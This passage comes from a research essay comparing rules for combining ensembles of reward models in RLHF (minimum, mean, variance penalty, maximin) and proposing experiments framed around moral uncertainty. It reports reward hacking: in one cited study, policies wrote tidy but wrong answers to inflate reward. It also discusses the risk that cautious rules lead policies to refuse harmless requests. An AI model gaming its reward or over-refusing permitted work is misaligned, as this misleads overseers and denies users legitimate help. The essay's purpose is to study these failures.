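The source of the labels probably matters most. The gold model in Coste and colleagues' experiments both labeled the data and scored the results. If it scores lists highly, a policy that writes only lists looks successful. Such a test detects only the reward models' mistakes in imitating the gold model. Some of these mistakes differ between copies trained from different seeds, and pessimistic rules are good at removing the ones that differ. Human preference data can also contain a slight tendency, such as a mild preference for longer summaries, that every reward model exaggerates in the same way.

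Cautious aggregation also had more reward-model error to guard against in the earlier study, because the reward models were smaller, many were trained on flipped labels, and the search covered up to 12,500 responses instead of 64. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that they trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each KL coefficient, whereas Coste and colleagues read the trade-off between reward and KL from a single run. Partway through a run, the policy may not yet be the best one available at that KL distance.

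The two sets of results are compatible if pessimism removes errors that only some members make and leaves those that all members make. Training with more varied members can still fail. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different families judged a policy's solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the policy trained on the average of their verdicts. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average verdict kept rising.

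### Newer experiments on pessimism

Zhang and colleagues trained one policy against their milder adversary, which is limited to one set of weights for all responses, and another with a separate penalty for each response, based on the same uncertainty estimates. The first policy won 67% of comparisons and lost 30% on summaries, and won 36% and lost 24.5% on dialogue. These results don't isolate the effect of milder pessimism, because the first policy's training method also compares each response with a reference answer. On summaries, the full method beat a version without references by 74% to 17%.

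PEPO applies the minimum rule to policies instead of reward models. Its tests include a 34-billion-parameter model, the largest in any of these experiments, and mainly compare PEPO with a single policy trained by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, the DPO policies' win rates against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off. Two or three ensemble members were enough for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Adding more made two of those models worse, because each member then learned from a smaller share of the data. The main comparison doesn't include an average of the same members, so the benefit could come from using an ensemble rather than from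 the minimum rule.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise unfamiliarity instead of disagreement. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. If the network predicts badly for a new response, that response is probably unlike those in the network's training data, so they lower its reward. They tested this by choosing among 512 responses to each problem from a 3-billion-parameter policy.

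| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | **81.1%** | 80.3% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | **11.9%** |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 1.7% | 11.0% | **22.1%** |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell as the number of samples grew. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best. A penalty like this could catch an error that every member of an ensemble shares, if the error appears in unusual responses. It would also penalise correct responses that are unusual. This does little harm in school arithmetic, where good solutions look alike, but in ethics it would favour conventional answers over sound, unfamiliar ones.

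Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that training a model more cautiously at first, with a stronger KL penalty, can lead to more damage in later training. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three penalty strengths, then trained each version further on the mean of three reward models while tracking its accuracy on GSM8K. They measured damage by adding up the periods when the learned reward had risen more than accuracy, relative to where each started. The total was 31.1 after the weakest penalty, 43.0 after the middle one and 145.8 after the strongest.

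This is weak evidence. The experiment covered only three settings and one family of models. Accuracy was ahead most of the time, and the damage measure excludes those periods. The versions with a stronger penalty in the first phase also had a larger penalty setting in the second, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty makes responses less varied and therefore easier to exploit. But variety, measured by entropy, was nearly identical at all three settings, and their derivation implies that it should rise with the penalty. Even if the paradox is real, it concerns staying close to a starting model, so it wouldn't count against the minimum rule or the variance penalty.

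### Members that measure different things

Reward models that are near-copies of each other can't show how a rule trades one value against another. The closest evidence comes from *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which gave mathematics models equally weighted rewards for correct answers, correct format and suitable length. Over five training steps, the policy learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were usually wrong, and the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

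Yuan and colleagues blame the aggregation and not the three rewards, which were all sound. When rewards are summed, a correct but untidy answer can get the same total as a tidy but wrong one, and tidiness is easier to learn. They propose shifting weight towards whichever reward is lagging, unstable or no longer improving, which resembles a mild form of maximin, the rule that gives priority to the worst-off. For a model with 4 billion parameters, average accuracy on three tests was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights, and 60.7% after training with shifting weights.

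Equal weighting did well by its own standard, however. The plain average of accuracy, format and length was 75.4% with equal weights and 66.8% with shifting ones, so someone who valued the three equally should prefer the first result. The equal-weight result looks like hacking because nobody thinks a wrong answer with the right format and length is worth two thirds of a perfect one, so much of the problem is the choice of weights. That choice may not be the whole problem, since a second model did slightly better with shifting weights even on the plain average.

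No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on reward models for rival moral theories and compared the aggregation rules. Ecoffet and Lehman compared rules for aggregating rival theories, but in grid worlds. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical reasoning, with a reward based on keywords and on the decision reached. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to argue from one assigned ethical framework, rewarding the arguments that the model itself judges better. A logic solver first confirms that no option satisfies every duty in a dilemma. Such dilemmas would suit a comparison of aggregation rules because they allow compromises like Susan's option B, which neither of her theories fully endorses.

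### Blandness and refusal

A policy that avoids whatever any reward model in the ensemble dislikes might give vague answers or refuse harmless requests. If response B in the running example were a polite refusal, only the variance penalty would pick it, so on those numbers the variance penalty is the rule most likely to encourage refusals. Whether it does so in practice depends on whether reward models agree more about refusals than about real answers. An engineer could test this without training a policy, by scoring a few hundred stock refusals with an existing ensemble.

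Nobody seems to have measured refusal rates under the different rules, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Coste and colleagues printed some sample answers, including replies to a question about the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model repeated that the airport was a major hub until it reached the length limit. The policy trained under the minimum rule placed the airport 43 miles away, and the one trained under the variance penalty placed it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south. Both answers are wrong, but they are specific rather than bland, although such a small policy may not reveal much about larger ones.

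In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, the reward for factual accuracy led policies to leave numbers out of their summaries, which made the summaries look bland. A cautious rule wasn't the cause, because policies trained on each reward model alone did the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues' cautious reward model lost a little accuracy in judging helpfulness, but they didn't train a policy on it.

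PEPO's developers suggest that the policy answer "I do not know" when repeated sampling finds no response that all the members consider likely, but they haven't tested this. If the members represented moral theories, the policy would decline to answer the most contested questions, which its users may or may not want.

### Predictions and observations

For each rule, the table gives the behaviour that the philosophical arguments lead one to expect and the nearest observation in a trained model.

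| Rule | Expected behaviour | Observed? |
|---|---|---|
| Single best model | Ignores every other view, and can switch abruptly when another model becomes the favourite | Policies exploit the model's flaws; no test of switching |
| Mean | Finds compromises, but an extreme member can take over | Drift towards disputed responses (Coste and colleagues); easy rewards crowd out a hard one (Yuan and colleagues); no test with a deliberately extreme member |
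| Minimum | Avoids anything a member scores very low, and can fall under the control of the harshest member | Less overoptimization (Coste and colleagues), but often lower win rates than the mean (Eisenstein and colleagues); no test with a harsh member |
| Variance penalty | Prefers responses the members agree on, even over one they all score higher | Disagreement stays low (Coste and colleagues); nobody has reported looking for violations of dominance |
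| Soft minimum | Moves from the mean to the minimum as τ falls | Absent from these comparisons |
| Median | Ignores a minority's strong objection | Win rates close to the other rules (Eisenstein and colleagues), but with near-copies there was no minority view to ignore |
| Normalise, then average | Gives each value equal say | Yes, for accuracy and readability in translation; less so when one reward is much easier to learn |
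| MaxMin-RLHF | Helps the worst-off group | A small gain with simulated users |
| Voting | Protects theories from inflated stakes | In grid worlds only |
| Bargaining | Leaves no party worse off than with no agreement | Mixed, and only for bargains over single training updates |

Of these gaps, the missing data on dominance violations would be the easiest to fill, because best-of-n already produces every member's score for every sampled response. A researcher could count from the saved scores how often the variance penalty selected a response when every member had scored the same alternative higher.

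### What a gold scorer can and cannot show

In an experiment with a gold scorer, true quality is by definition the score it gives. This amounts to assuming that one moral theory is true and measuring how well an agent who is unsure of it does by that theory's standards. It is a fair way to study error, and can show, for instance, that the minimum rule loses less than the mean when labels are noisy.

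Testing against a gold scorer can't show which rule is appropriate when the theories disagree. In Susan's case, a gold scorer for the view that chimpanzees don't matter would rank A first, and one for the view that they do would rank C first. Both would rank B second, although MacAskill and colleagues think she should clearly choose it. A test with only one gold scorer would therefore always count B as a mistake. Averaging the results over both gold scorers would favour B, but calculating that average requires assuming credences and a common unit, which are much of what philosophers dispute.

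The gold scorer can also misjudge what it is meant to measure. Eisenstein and colleagues' main judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. When they used a separate language model as the judge, they found more reward hacking, with win rates falling as policies moved further from the starting model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* recommends pairing a learned judge with a different mechanism, such as an exact answer checker, which isn't available for moral questions.

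A better experiment would start with two or three moral theories. People trained in ethics would compare responses by the standards of one theory at a time, and an engineer would train five reward models on each theory's comparisons. Averaging each theory's five models would remove much of the random error, so most of the remaining disagreement between theories would be moral. The engineer would then train the same starting model under each rule until every policy had moved equally far from it. New judges would score the results by each theory's standards, without combining the scores.

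The engineer could then test several of the predictions. As the credence in one theory rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the policy should change gradually under the mean rule and not at all under the minimum rule. Splitting a theory into two versions that share its credence should not change the mean. To test for fanaticism, the engineer could add a reward model with a weight of 0.01 that gives an enormous score to some harmless phrase, and see which policies start using the phrase. The engineer could also measure refusals with a set of innocuous requests, and use dilemmas like Susan's to see which policies find the compromise.

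The test would have to be large, because the rules may differ only slightly. In Eisenstein and colleagues' summaries, the mean won 90.0% of comparisons and the minimum 88.3%. If the two policies answered separate prompts, each would need about 2,700 for a gap of that size to be twice its standard error.
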